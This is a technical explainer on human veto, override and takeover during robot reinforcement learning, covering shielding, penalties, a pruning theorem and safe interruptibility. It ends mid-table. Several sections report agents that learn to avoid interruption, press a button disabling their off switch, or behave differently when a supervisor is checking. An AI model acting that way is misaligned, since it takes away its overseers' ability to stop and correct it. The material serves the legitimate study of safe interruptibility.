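# Human veto and override of a robot's proposed actions during reinforcement learning

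## How a human veto works inside a robot's learning loop

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers have used this method to teach robot arms to insert memory cards into motherboards and flip objects in a pan. But a robot's errors can break things or hurt people. One safeguard puts a human supervisor between the robot's learned controller and its motors, who watches and can stop or replace an action before the motors carry it out.

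### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the robot observes a state (camera images, joint positions, the force on its gripper) and outputs an action, such as a small movement of the arm. The world changes, and the robot receives a numerical reward, which in many robot tasks is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. The policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions. Training adjusts it to raise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ..., where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, set γ to 0.97 for the memory-card task and ran the arm at ten steps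 a second, so a reward ten seconds away counted for about 5% of an immediate one.

Many algorithms estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. Suppose the robot takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. A standard algorithm then moves its estimate Q(s, a) some way towards r + γ·max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The algorithm updates its estimate for an action only when the data contain that action or one it treats as similar. The robot therefore has to explore, sometimes taking actions that do not currently look best, because one of them may turn out better than its estimate.

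An algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the world has no basis for rating a harmful action below a harmless one. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that a model-free agent, one that does not build a predictive model of its surroundings, will avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or something like it. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) make the same claim about robots in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*. A robot can partly avoid this problem by making its mistakes in a simulator first or by first imitating a human. Saunders and colleagues doubt that either is enough alone, since simulators model people badly and an imitator can still drift into unsafe behaviour, especially once trial and error resumes. They are more hopeful about agents that learn a model, which might infer a danger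 from safe experience, much as a chemist avoids a compound that nobody has ever touched.

### One control step with a supervisor

With a supervisor in the loop, the policy only proposes an action, and the robot may execute a different one. In the scheme of Saunders and colleagues, the supervisor sees the state s and the proposed action a. If a is acceptable, the robot executes it and learning continues as usual. If a is catastrophic, the supervisor substitutes a safe action, and a penalty replaces the ordinary reward. In both cases the system stores the pair (s, a) with a label for whether the supervisor blocked the action. These labeled pairs can later be used to train a blocker, a classifier that vetoes actions in the supervisor's place.

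The learning algorithm also records the state, action, reward and next state of each step, often in a replay buffer, a store of past steps on which the policy trains repeatedly. When a human intervenes, the designer must choose whether to record the proposed action or the executed one. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods with automatic safety checks, lists four ways to fill in the record, and the choice affects what the policy learns.

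A check can also come before the policy chooses an action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a version of their "shield", an automatic checker computed from formal safety rules, that gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A person can hardly write such a list several times a second, so human supervision nearly always comes after the policy has chosen.

When the supervisor rejects an action, the mildest response is for the robot to stay put and propose another. This is a veto in the strict sense, because the supervisor rejects the action without saying which one would be best. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a faster variant in which the policy submits a ranked list of actions and the checker executes the highest-ranked safe one. Waiting for a new proposal is easy in a game, which can pause, but a robot arm already in motion keeps moving in the meantime.

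The system can also replace a blocked action with a fallback, a fixed safe action such as stopping. In their version of the video game Pong, Saunders and colleagues replaced every blocked move with "up", away from the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. Krasowski and colleagues note that a failsafe controller may be the only feasible replacement when there is no time to work out the full set of safe actions. The fallback has to be safe in the state where it runs, so stopping suits a slow arm over a table but not a drone in the air.

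The supervisor can instead override the robot by supplying an action for that step. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the human as a function that receives the proposed action and returns either that action, if it is acceptable, or a different one.

Finally, the supervisor can take over and steer for several steps. In the system of Luo and colleagues, an operator can take control of the arm at any step using a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions, and keep control up to a set limit. The operator can do this several times in one attempt. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which describes a system with a takeover pedal, calculates the intervention rate as the share of steps in the last five attempts that were under human control.

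Steering requires more from the supervisor than rejecting does, and people do not always steer well. *Q-OIL* (2026) reports a study in which eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections, measured against a reference for the best achievable return.

### The penalty

Blocking a dangerous action prevents harm, but the policy may learn little from it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to score a rejected proposal. The designer can give it a negative reward or the reward earned by the action that replaced it. Under the second rule, the algorithm may rate a dangerous proposal as good, because a safe action always runs in its place and earns the reward. The policy then has no reason to stop proposing it, so the check has to stay on permanently. Alshiekh and colleagues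 keep the check on under the first rule too, because a penalty does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an automatic checker blocked unsafe actions in place of a human. Some agents received a reward of −100 for each blocked action and updated their Q-values for it, although the action never ran. They learned better than agents without this feedback, which failed to learn the safety constraint and, once the checker was removed, committed more violations than agents that had trained with no protection at all. Krasowski and colleagues also found that a penalty improved training on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor.

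In two of their games, Saunders and colleagues set the penalty higher than the most reward an agent could earn in an episode, so that no later gain could make a catastrophe worthwhile.

### The lava gridworld

Abel and colleagues illustrate the whole mechanism with a small grid, where the agent moves one square at a time. The reward is +1 at the goal square, −200 at lava squares, and 0 at all others. Each square has a two-digit name that gives its column and then its row.

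Suppose the agent is on square 34 and proposes to move down. Square 33 is plain floor, so the supervisor allows the move, and the agent records state 34, action down, reward 0 and next state 33. The agent then proposes to move right onto square 43, which is lava. The supervisor sends no action to the environment, so the agent stays on square 33 and receives a made-up result, with next state 33 and a reward of −200 or lower.

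If the algorithm starts all its Q-value estimates at zero and moves each one halfway towards its target, this one blocked attempt lowers its estimate for "right" on square 33 from 0 to about −100. The value of a safe move is always between 0 and 1, because the goal is the only square that gives a reward. The agent has therefore learned nearly what it would have learned by falling in, and from then on it will propose "right" on that square only as a random exploratory move.

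The agent learns to avoid a blocked move mainly because of the penalty. If the supervisor returned "same state, reward 0" instead, the agent would only lose a step. With a discount factor of 0.97, the blocked move's Q-value would settle 3% below that of the best move from the same square, a small margin to rely on once the supervisor is no longer there.

When a human blocks an action, the agent receives a large negative reward and stays in the same state. It gets no signal that a human intervened, so it cannot distinguish the veto from the environment's normal response. The method therefore works with any learning algorithm, without access to the agent's internals. Abel and colleagues also prove that a supervisor with only approximate knowledge can block bad actions without ever blocking the best one. On a grid this small, the human can eventually stop supervising. A table stores each blocked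 pair of state and action, and once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action, a program can use the table to take over the blocking. A robot with a camera never sees exactly the same state twice, so it needs a blocker that generalises instead of a table.

### Catastrophic actions and merely poor ones

In the gridworld, a wrong turn on plain floor wastes only a little time, and the supervisor allows it. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one the supervisor finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. In their example of a learner driver, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic but driving slowly is tolerable. They deliberately leave the definition to the supervisor's judgement instead of formalising it. The distinction matters because a policy learns from its poor actions, and a supervisor who stops all of them leaves it little to learn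 from. Luo and colleagues observed something similar with real robot arms, where the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

In practice, supervisors also intervene over problems that are less than catastrophic. Participants in *Q-OIL* intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour unsuccessful or its progress too slow. A log of interventions can therefore include harmless behaviour, and a blocker trained on it would learn to veto slow actions as well as harmful ones.

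### Harms that a last-moment veto cannot prevent

The agent is safe from the lava on square 43 until the move that takes it onto that square. Saunders and colleagues call such harms locally avoidable. They chose only harms of this kind for their experiments, so the human had to recognise and avert imminent danger but didn't need to be good at the game. Losing a point in Pong is not locally avoidable, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball slips past the paddle.

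Abel and colleagues make the same distinction with cars. A slow car can brake at the last second, but the supervisor of a car with a lot of momentum has to see the danger earlier. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed. At a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, a car moving at 2 metres per second stops in 40 centimetres, while one moving at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres.

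Preventing some harms requires vetoing an action that looks harmless. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank. Its inlet valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds and can let in 2 litres a second, while the outflow may be zero. Their checker forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres. At 94 litres nothing is wrong yet, but 6 more litres could flow in before the valve may close. The checker can apply this rule because it uses a model of the tank to work out the consequences in advance, which a human supervisor has to do by foresight.

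Random outcomes add a further difficulty. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a lava grid on which the agent can slip, so a step beside the lava may end in it. An automatic checker estimates the risk of every action in every state and, depending on how strict its threshold is, keeps the agent a minimum distance from the edge.

### The timing condition

A veto works only if the supervisor can see and stop the action before it takes effect. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the environment must therefore run slowly enough for a human to intervene, which rules out inherently fast tasks. They slowed their games down for the human phase, and in Pong the person still took 0.8 seconds on average to process one observation. A robot arm running at ten steps a second would execute eight commands in that time.

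Stopping a robot by voice takes longer still. *Mirror Eyes* (2025) compared two designs of robot eyes in an experiment with 33 participants and timed how soon people told a mistaken robot to stop. For errors in the first step of the task, the command came an average of 4.7 seconds into the robot's routine with one design and 5.5 seconds with the other. These figures overstate reaction time because the clock started before the mistake was visible, but they span about fifty control steps of a ten-hertz arm. Some tasks end sooner. Luo and colleagues trained an arm to whip a block out of a Jenga tower in at most 20 steps, or two seconds. They judged live corrections impractical for this task and gave the robot 30 recorded demonstrations instead.

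Operators can review actions before they happen on some robots that move in discrete stages. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes operators who inspected a preview of a humanoid's next motions before executing them, in a competition where a single fall would have meant losing. The system can draw the planned motion as a transparent robot and turn it red where the pose is infeasible. For a robot in continuous motion, the operator in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) sees the gripper's upcoming path overlaid on their view of the workspace. The operator can step in before an expected error and hand control back when the path looks acceptable. In this case, the operator judges a short stretch of motion made up of many commands.

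On fast robots, most "vetoes" are takeovers rather than reviews of single commands. A person sees the arm heading somewhere bad and grabs the controls shortly before the harm would occur. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes human takeover as a response to exploration that has become unsafe or unproductive. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a supervisor who steps in only after the robot's total error over a recent window exceeds a threshold, and then steers for as long as necessary.

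By the time the supervisor takes over, the robot has already run the commands that caused the trouble. The supervisor rejects where the robot was heading without marking which command was wrong. Luo and colleagues' system stores the human's steps in both the replay buffer and a separate store of demonstrations. It puts the policy's steps from before the takeover only in the replay buffer, with no penalty.

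## Why rejecting an action needs less knowledge than choosing one

A supervisor can see that a robot arm is about to hit the table without knowing the best angle for inserting a memory card. Abel and colleagues formalize this idea in their theorem on supervisors with approximate knowledge.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem applies to problems with a finite number of states, which the robot observes fully. Let Q(a) be the expected return if the robot takes action a in the current state and then acts optimally. The supervisor does not know Q(a) but has an estimate, H(a), that is off by at most β for any action in any state. The supervisor rejects every action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate.

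Under this rule the supervisor never rejects the best action, and every action that survives has a true value within 4β of the best.

To prove the first part, let a be the best action and b the supervisor's favourite. The supervisor underrates a by at most β, so H(a) ≥ Q(a) − β. Because a is the best action, Q(a) ≥ Q(b). The supervisor overrates b by at most β, so Q(b) ≥ H(b) − β. Together these give H(a) ≥ H(b) − 2β. The right-hand side is the cut-off, so a is not rejected.

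For the second part, take any surviving action x. Its true value is at least H(x) − β, and H(x) is at least H(b) − 2β because x survived. H(b) is at least H(a) because b is the favourite, and H(a) is at least Q(a) − β. Together, these give Q(x) ≥ Q(a) − 4β. The loss can reach 4β. For example, with β = 1, if the best action is worth 10 but rated 9, and another is worth 6 but rated 7, the cut-off is 9 − 2 = 7, so the second action survives although it is worth 4 less.

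The same argument appears in work on bandit problems, where each decision stands alone. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021), a program estimates the values from data and removes actions in phases. Its error bound halves with each phase and the cut-off tightens accordingly, so it eventually removes every inferior action, which a supervisor with a fixed β never does.

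### An example with four actions

Suppose β = 1 and the supervisor rates four actions as follows. The highest estimate is 9.9, so the cut-off is 7.9.

| Action | True value | Supervisor's estimate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9.2 | allowed |
| B | 9 | 9.9 | allowed |
| C | 7 | 7.5 | rejected |
| D | −50 | −49.5 | rejected |

The supervisor wrongly believes that B is the best action. An override would make the robot take B and lose 1 point every time, and the robot would never find out what A is worth. With a veto, the robot can still try both A and B, and it will learn from the rewards that A is better.

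On a single step, though, the override has the better worst case. The supervisor's favourite can be at most 2β below the best action, because the supervisor overrates it by at most β and underrates the best one by at most β. An action that survives the veto can be 4β below. The veto's advantage is that the learner can still reach the best action, but some actions it takes in the meantime may be worse than the supervisor's favourite.

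The example also shows that the supervisor needs to know much less to reject D than to choose A. To be sure of picking A over B, the supervisor needs estimates accurate to within 0.5, because the two actions differ by only 1. The rule always removes any action more than 4β below the best. D is 60 below, so a supervisor whose estimates were off by almost 15 would still reject D and keep A, despite being unable to rank A, B and C.

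Human supervisors don't compute these numbers while watching a robot. In practice, the rule amounts to rejecting actions that look much worse than one's own choice and allowing those that look nearly as good. However, the theorem makes the strong assumption that the supervisor's error is bounded everywhere. A usually accurate supervisor may rate a hazard they have never seen as harmless, in which case the theorem's guarantee does not hold.

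Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, apply similar reasoning to the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Finding the best treatment would require knowing the outcomes of every possible treatment, and doctors cannot experiment on patients to learn them. But the records may contain enough data to show that a particular treatment tends to end badly. The method uses this information as a graded veto. If a treatment has an 80% chance of leading to death or to a state from which no treatment can save the patient, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. Fatemi and colleagues estimate from past records, without a trial, that 12% of the treatments that terminally ill patients received reduced their chances of survival.

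### The bound covers one action, not the total

Abel and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the total return of the agent's policy is always within 4β of optimal. Their proof does not establish this, because it compares the values of single actions, and each value assumes that the robot acts optimally afterwards. A robot that picks a poor but permitted action now may pick another at the next step, and lose up to 4β each time.

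The problem can arise with only two actions. Suppose both leave the robot in the same state, but one gives a reward of 4 per step and the other gives 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the best possible return is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. Taking the zero-reward action once and the other action from then on returns 0.9 × 40 = 36. If β = 1 and the supervisor rates the two actions at 39 and 37, the cut-off is 37, so the supervisor rejects neither. The robot can then take the zero-reward action at every step and earn 0, which is 40 below the best possible return, rather than the 4 it would lose by taking that action once.

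The general formula follows from a standard result called the performance difference lemma. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a proof. Let V(s) be the best return obtainable from state s. At each step, the robot's loss is V(s) minus the reward it receives and minus γ·V(s′), where s′ is the next state. Discount each loss by its place in time and add them all up. The V terms from neighbouring steps cancel, leaving the optimal return from the starting state minus the return the policy actually earns. The total shortfall is therefore the discounted sum of the losses at each step. If each is at most 4β, the total is at most

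4β(1 + γ + γ² + ...) = 4β/(1 − γ).

With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this is 40, which equals the loss in the two-action example. With γ = 0.97, the value Luo and colleagues used for the memory card, it is about 133.

Overrides accumulate losses in the same way. A policy that always takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value can lose up to 2β/(1 − γ), which is 20 in the example. Singh and Yee published this bound in 1994, and *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) restates it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) derives a similar bound for errors in the values of states, which it calls pessimistic but finite, and calculates that a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies the error by up to 198.

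The corrected bound describes the worst policy that the vetoes allow, and a competent learner should do better. In the two-action example, the robot will discover the 4-point reward the first time it tries the better action. Because the vetoes never remove the best action in any state, the robot can still learn the optimal policy, and its loss can shrink to zero with experience. A mistaken override, by contrast, causes loss for as long as the supervisor keeps imposing it.

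### The cost of rejecting too much

The guarantee depends on the supervisor leaving a margin of 2β. If the supervisor in the four-action example were overconfident and used a margin of 0.5, the cut-off would rise to 9.4. The supervisor would then reject A, the best action, and the learner could do no better than B.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, bound the return lost by blocking actions that the best policy would take. They study an automatic rule that hands control to a backup policy when a proposed action looks too risky. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and P is the discounted probability that the best policy would trigger the rule, the learned policy's return can fall short of the best policy's by up to 2P/(1 − γ), plus any shortfall from the training algorithm itself. With γ = 0.9, the largest possible return is 10,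 and P = 0.05 gives a loss of up to 1 from intervention. They describe this loss as unavoidable for any method based on intervention, because the robot cannot explore what lies beyond a blocked action.

Whether a restriction does lasting damage can depend on its exact form. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) compares two rules on a four-by-four grid. One forbids moving right twice in a row. The robot can still try moving right from any square if it gets there by a suitable route. The other rule allows a move right only immediately after two moves up. Under this rule, a robot in the lower two rows can never move right, so it never learns what that move is worth there. Chen's method can check in advance whether a rule still allows the robot to find the optimal policy, but only if the environment is known and deterministic. A human who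 vetoes the same action in the same state every time permanently prevents the robot from trying it there.

### How much the learner gets from a rejection

A veto removes one option and leaves the learner to search among the rest. If exactly one of 100 actions is right, nothing distinguishes them beforehand, and feedback is only "right" or "wrong", the learner needs about 50 attempts on average to find the right action, whereas it needs no search if a supervisor names that action.

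Theorists have measured this difference in classification, where a learner assigns each case one of k labels. Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, showed that telling the learner only whether each guess was correct, instead of giving it the correct label, multiplies the error rate by at most 8k·log k if one of the rules it can choose from fits all the data. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, showed that this factor is at most proportional to k for learners that may guess at random, and that for some problems no learner can do better.

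These results do not transfer directly to robots, because a robot often has many acceptable actions and also learns from the rewards of the actions it executes. Still, the number of options matters. If a command to an arm has six numbers, each with ten possible values, there are a million possible commands. A veto on one of them is useful only if the learner extends it to similar commands, and the learner may extend it too far or not far enough.

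An override gives the robot an action to copy where it needs one, in a state it reached by its own behaviour. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, counts this as a main benefit of intervention. But to override, the supervisor has to know a better action than the robot's and carry it out in time, which people often fail to do.

A full demonstration requires the most skill at the task, because the human has to complete all of it through the robot's controls. However, the human does not have to watch for errors or react to them. The learner gets a long sequence of good actions, but mostly in states that a skilled operator visits. The demonstration may not show it how to recover from its own mistakes, or which departures from the demonstrated actions would be harmful.

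| | What the supervisor must know | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | That the proposed action is much worse than some alternative | One action to avoid in this state |
| Override | A better action, in time to execute it | One action to copy, in a state the robot reached itself |
| Demonstration | How to complete the whole task | Many actions to copy, mostly in states a skilled person visits |

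A system can combine a rejection with a replacement. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, the policy keeps predicting actions while the operator steers, but the robot does not execute them. The system pairs each prediction with what the human did next, and later trains the policy to prefer the human's version. It leaves out the prediction that the operator accepts when handing back control. These preference labels are rough because the operator never judges each prediction separately. A takeover that ends before the next scheduled prediction yields no pair.

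### States with no safe action

The pruning theorem compares actions only with the best one available. If the four true values were −50, −51, −55 and −60, the rule would still let the robot take the action worth −50. A supervisor who rejected every catastrophic action would reject all four, leaving the robot no action to take.

Such states exist for any machine that cannot stop quickly. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses the term "inevitable collision state" for a state from which every path the vehicle can fly eventually enters forbidden space. An aircraft that has flown too far up a narrowing valley may be in such a state long before it hits anything. Fatemi and colleagues call the medical equivalent a dead-end. In their toy example, an agent that enters a dead-end may take many more steps before it reaches the "death gate", but none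 of its choices can prevent that outcome.

The last useful veto therefore comes one step before the dead-end and, as with the water tank, the person has to foresee the harm. Rejecting an action is easier than choosing one when the harm is immediate, but this advantage shrinks the further in the future the harm is.

Dead-ends also affect what the robot learns. Wagener and colleagues require their rule to leave at least one action unblocked in every state. Otherwise, no finite penalty guarantees that the trained policy will avoid blocked actions, because the rewards earned beforehand can outweigh the penalty. Abel and colleagues' rule always meets this condition because it never blocks the supervisor's favourite action. A human who judges each action by an absolute standard may block every action in a state.

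### What the robot does instead

The 4β bound assumes that a rejected action leaves the robot in the same state. It does not cover cases where the robot runs a fallback instead, so someone has to know that the fallback is safe in the states where it runs. This requires some of the knowledge that a veto would otherwise make unnecessary.

Standing still is often the right choice. For robots that follow spoken or written commands, *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) recommends it as the default when no instruction has arrived or when the robot cannot carry out the instruction in its current scene.

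Stopping works less well among moving people. *EvoPlan* (2026) tested an automatic safety check on a simulated robot navigating among pedestrians, over 1,839 episodes. The check reduced collisions with people directly ahead, which a stop would have prevented, from 241 to 44. Collisions with people who crossed the robot's path from the side or behind fell only from 455 to 297. These results may make stopping look safer than it is, because the simulator records a collision only when the robot tries to move, so it could not count people walking into a stationary robot.

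Cutting the power to a two-legged robot can itself cause an accident. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, put the average weight of current humanoids at 66 kilograms and warn that a failing one is likely to fall on whatever is beneath it, including a toddler or a pet. Most existing robot standards are written for machines that stay upright by themselves. ISO, the international standards body, has drafted safety requirements for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". Agility Robotics has built a humanoid that drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner, which leaves it less far to fall (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*).

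Some systems fall back on an action that nobody has shown to be safe. In *CereVLA* (2026), an automatic veto can cancel a small correction to the robot's movement, and the robot then executes the uncorrected action. The designers treat that action as a point of comparison and don't certify it as safe. Wagener and colleagues require more of their backup policy, which must be safe with high probability from the robot's starting states, though not from every state it might reach. For factories, *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends that engineers define approved exit states before a robot runs, so that withdrawing its permission to act triggers a response they have already chosen.

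## What learning algorithms do when their actions are replaced

When a fallback or an override runs, the robot executes an action that its policy did not choose, but the learning algorithm still updates the policy from that step. Some algorithms learn the same policy they would have learned without a supervisor, while others learn to avoid the supervisor's interventions.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is outside in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average. A robot that treats the shutdowns as part of its task learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outside boxes more important.

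Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if people stop the robot mainly when a job is going badly, the remaining data make that job look better than it is.

Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. They call an agent safely interruptible if its policy approaches the one that would be optimal if nobody ever interrupted it again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy instead of an event in the world, so the data look as if the robot had chosen to stop. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that newspapers misread this work as the invention of a "big red button". The hard part is training an agent that does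 not learn to avoid the button, since the button itself is easy to install.

### The modified-action decision process

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, generalize the idea by extending the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and a discount factor. In an ordinary MDP, the robot always executes the action its policy picks. They add a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when its policy is π, and call the result a modified-action MDP.

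Suppose that in some state the policy proposes "fast" 80% of the time and "slow" 20% of the time, and a supervisor replaces every "fast" with "stop". P_A then assigns 80% to "stop", 20% to "slow" and zero to "fast". Without a supervisor, P_A equals π.

The function takes the whole policy as its input, not just the action proposed at that moment, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects the policy's neural network before letting the robot proceed. Unintended changes, such as a damaged motor no longer carrying out certain commands, are mathematically the same kind of thing as a supervisor's veto, so the function covers them too.

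### What each algorithm converges to

Q-learning, the standard algorithm introduced earlier, and a close relative called Sarsa use updates of the same form. After action a takes the robot from state s to state s′ with reward r, the estimate changes as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the change. In Langlois and Everitt's versions, a is always the executed action. The algorithms differ in a′, the next action whose value goes into the update.

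Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the highest-rated action in s′, whether or not a supervisor would allow that action. Langlois and Everitt prove that these estimates converge to the optimal Q-values of the original MDP, without P_A. The proof requires that the robot execute every action in every state infinitely often.

Sarsa uses the robot's own next action, a′. With a supervisor present, this could mean the proposed action or the executed one, so there are two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the policy's proposals and converges to the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the robot executes next, so its estimate of the value of reaching s′ accounts for the supervisor's overrides from there on. However, the policy still chooses its current action as if that action were certain to run.

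Orseau and Armstrong had already proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Their counterexample for Sarsa is a world with two routes. The better route would be worth 2 without interruptions, but frequent interruptions reduce its value to at most 1.75. The other route is never interrupted and is worth 1.8, so Sarsa settles on it. Their repaired version, Safe Sarsa, is essentially the same as Virtual Sarsa.

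Empirical Sarsa may also have no policy to converge to. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the supervisor replaces an action only if the policy is certain to choose it. As long as the policy sometimes chooses something else, this action is worth more than 2 and the best alternative is worth exactly 2, so the policy should always choose this action. Once it does, the supervisor replaces the action and the value drops to −0.8, so no policy is consistent with its own value estimates.

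Direct reward maximisation does not use this kind of update. An evolution strategy, for example, tries out whole policies, adds up the reward each one earns and moves towards the better ones. It makes no assumption about how proposals turn into executed actions, so ideally it finds the policy that earns the most reward with the supervisor in place, taking all present and future overrides into account. Langlois and Everitt show that direct reward maximisation can learn to behave differently when a supervisor is checking.

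An earlier explanation for these differences was that some algorithms are off-policy and others are on-policy. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can learn about the best policy from data that another policy produced, while on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa learn about the policy they are following. Virtual Sarsa is an exception, because it is on-policy but still ignores overrides.

Many robot-learning systems use policy gradients to adjust the policy's action probabilities directly, and the theory covers these methods much less fully. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a choice between three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The environment tended to execute the actions to which the policy gave the lowest probability. The evolution strategy learned to exploit this and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always proposed the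 first action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the modification nor adapted to it successfully. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents two small test worlds in which these algorithms behave differently. In the off-switch world, the agent must pass through a corridor square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted. An interrupted agent stays there until the episode ends, losing 1 point per step for up to 100 steps. An agent that reaches the goal earns 50 points, minus 1 for each step. The agent can also detour to a button that disables the interruption. Pressing the button earns the most reward, but the designers want the agent not to press it.

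In the whisky world, the agent walks towards gold worth 50 points and can pick up a flask of whisky worth 5 on the way. After drinking it, the agent moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. Here the designers want the agent to foresee the effect and walk around the flask.

Leike and colleagues tested deep-learning agents in both worlds. Rainbow, an extended version of Q-learning, ignored the button and drank the whisky. A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, learned to press the button. When the researchers gave Rainbow a Sarsa update, it learned to avoid the whisky. Langlois and Everitt later ran their four algorithms on slightly modified versions of the two worlds.

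| Algorithm | Overrides it allows for | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | None | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | None | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Future ones only | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | All | Yes | No |

Every algorithm passes one of the two tests, interruption or drunkenness, and fails the other. This is because both worlds replace the agent's chosen actions with different ones, and an algorithm either takes such replacements into account or does not. Nothing in the mathematics distinguishes a legitimate interruption from the damage done by drunkenness.

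A designer can draw that distinction by choosing which action to record in the training data. If the data contain the action the agent chose before the whisky randomized it, Q-learning treats the random movement as a property of the world and learns to avoid the whisky. For interruptions, the designer can still record the executed action. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only when the replacement depends on what the policy does in the current state, which excludes a supervisor who reacts to the policy as a whole.

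The result depends on software details. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the action that ran during an interruption ("up") rather than the one it had proposed ("left"). They also turned off a common refinement that adds up the rewards of several steps before using an estimate. With three-step sums, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the sums include the rewards of the replaced actions. An engineer who turns on this refinement to speed up learning may therefore also change how the robot responds to its supervisor.

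### An example with two roads

A robot starts at A and chooses between two roads. Road 2 ends the trip with a reward of 5. Road 1 gives no reward and leads to B, where the robot can go "slow" for a reward of 4 or "fast". The current estimate for "fast" is 10, but whenever the robot chooses "fast", the supervisor replaces that action with "stop", which earns 0. There is no discounting.

If Q-learning records the executed action, then each time the policy proposes "fast" in B, the record contains "stop" with reward 0. The estimate for "stop" becomes 0, while the estimate for "fast" stays at 10 because there is no data to change it. Q-learning values road 1 at the best estimate in B, which is 10, and this is higher than its value for road 2. The robot therefore keeps driving to B, proposing "fast" and getting no reward.

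Empirical Sarsa values road 1 by what the robot actually does next, which is "stop", so the estimate for road 1 falls to 0 and the robot takes road 2. But the estimate for "fast" is still 10, so the robot would propose "fast" again if something put it in B.

Finally, suppose Q-learning records the proposed action with its actual outcome. It then records "fast" with reward 0, so its estimate for "fast" falls to 0. The best remaining option in B is "slow", so road 1 is worth 4 and the robot takes road 2.

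The last two methods give the same result here, but they would give different results if road 2 had a reward of only 3. The best permitted plan would then be to go to B and drive slowly. Empirical Sarsa would miss this plan because its policy would still propose "fast" on arrival.

| | Estimate for "fast" | Estimate for road 1 | If road 2 pays 5 | If road 2 pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, executed action recorded | 10 | 10 | Road 1, earns 0 | Road 1, earns 0 |
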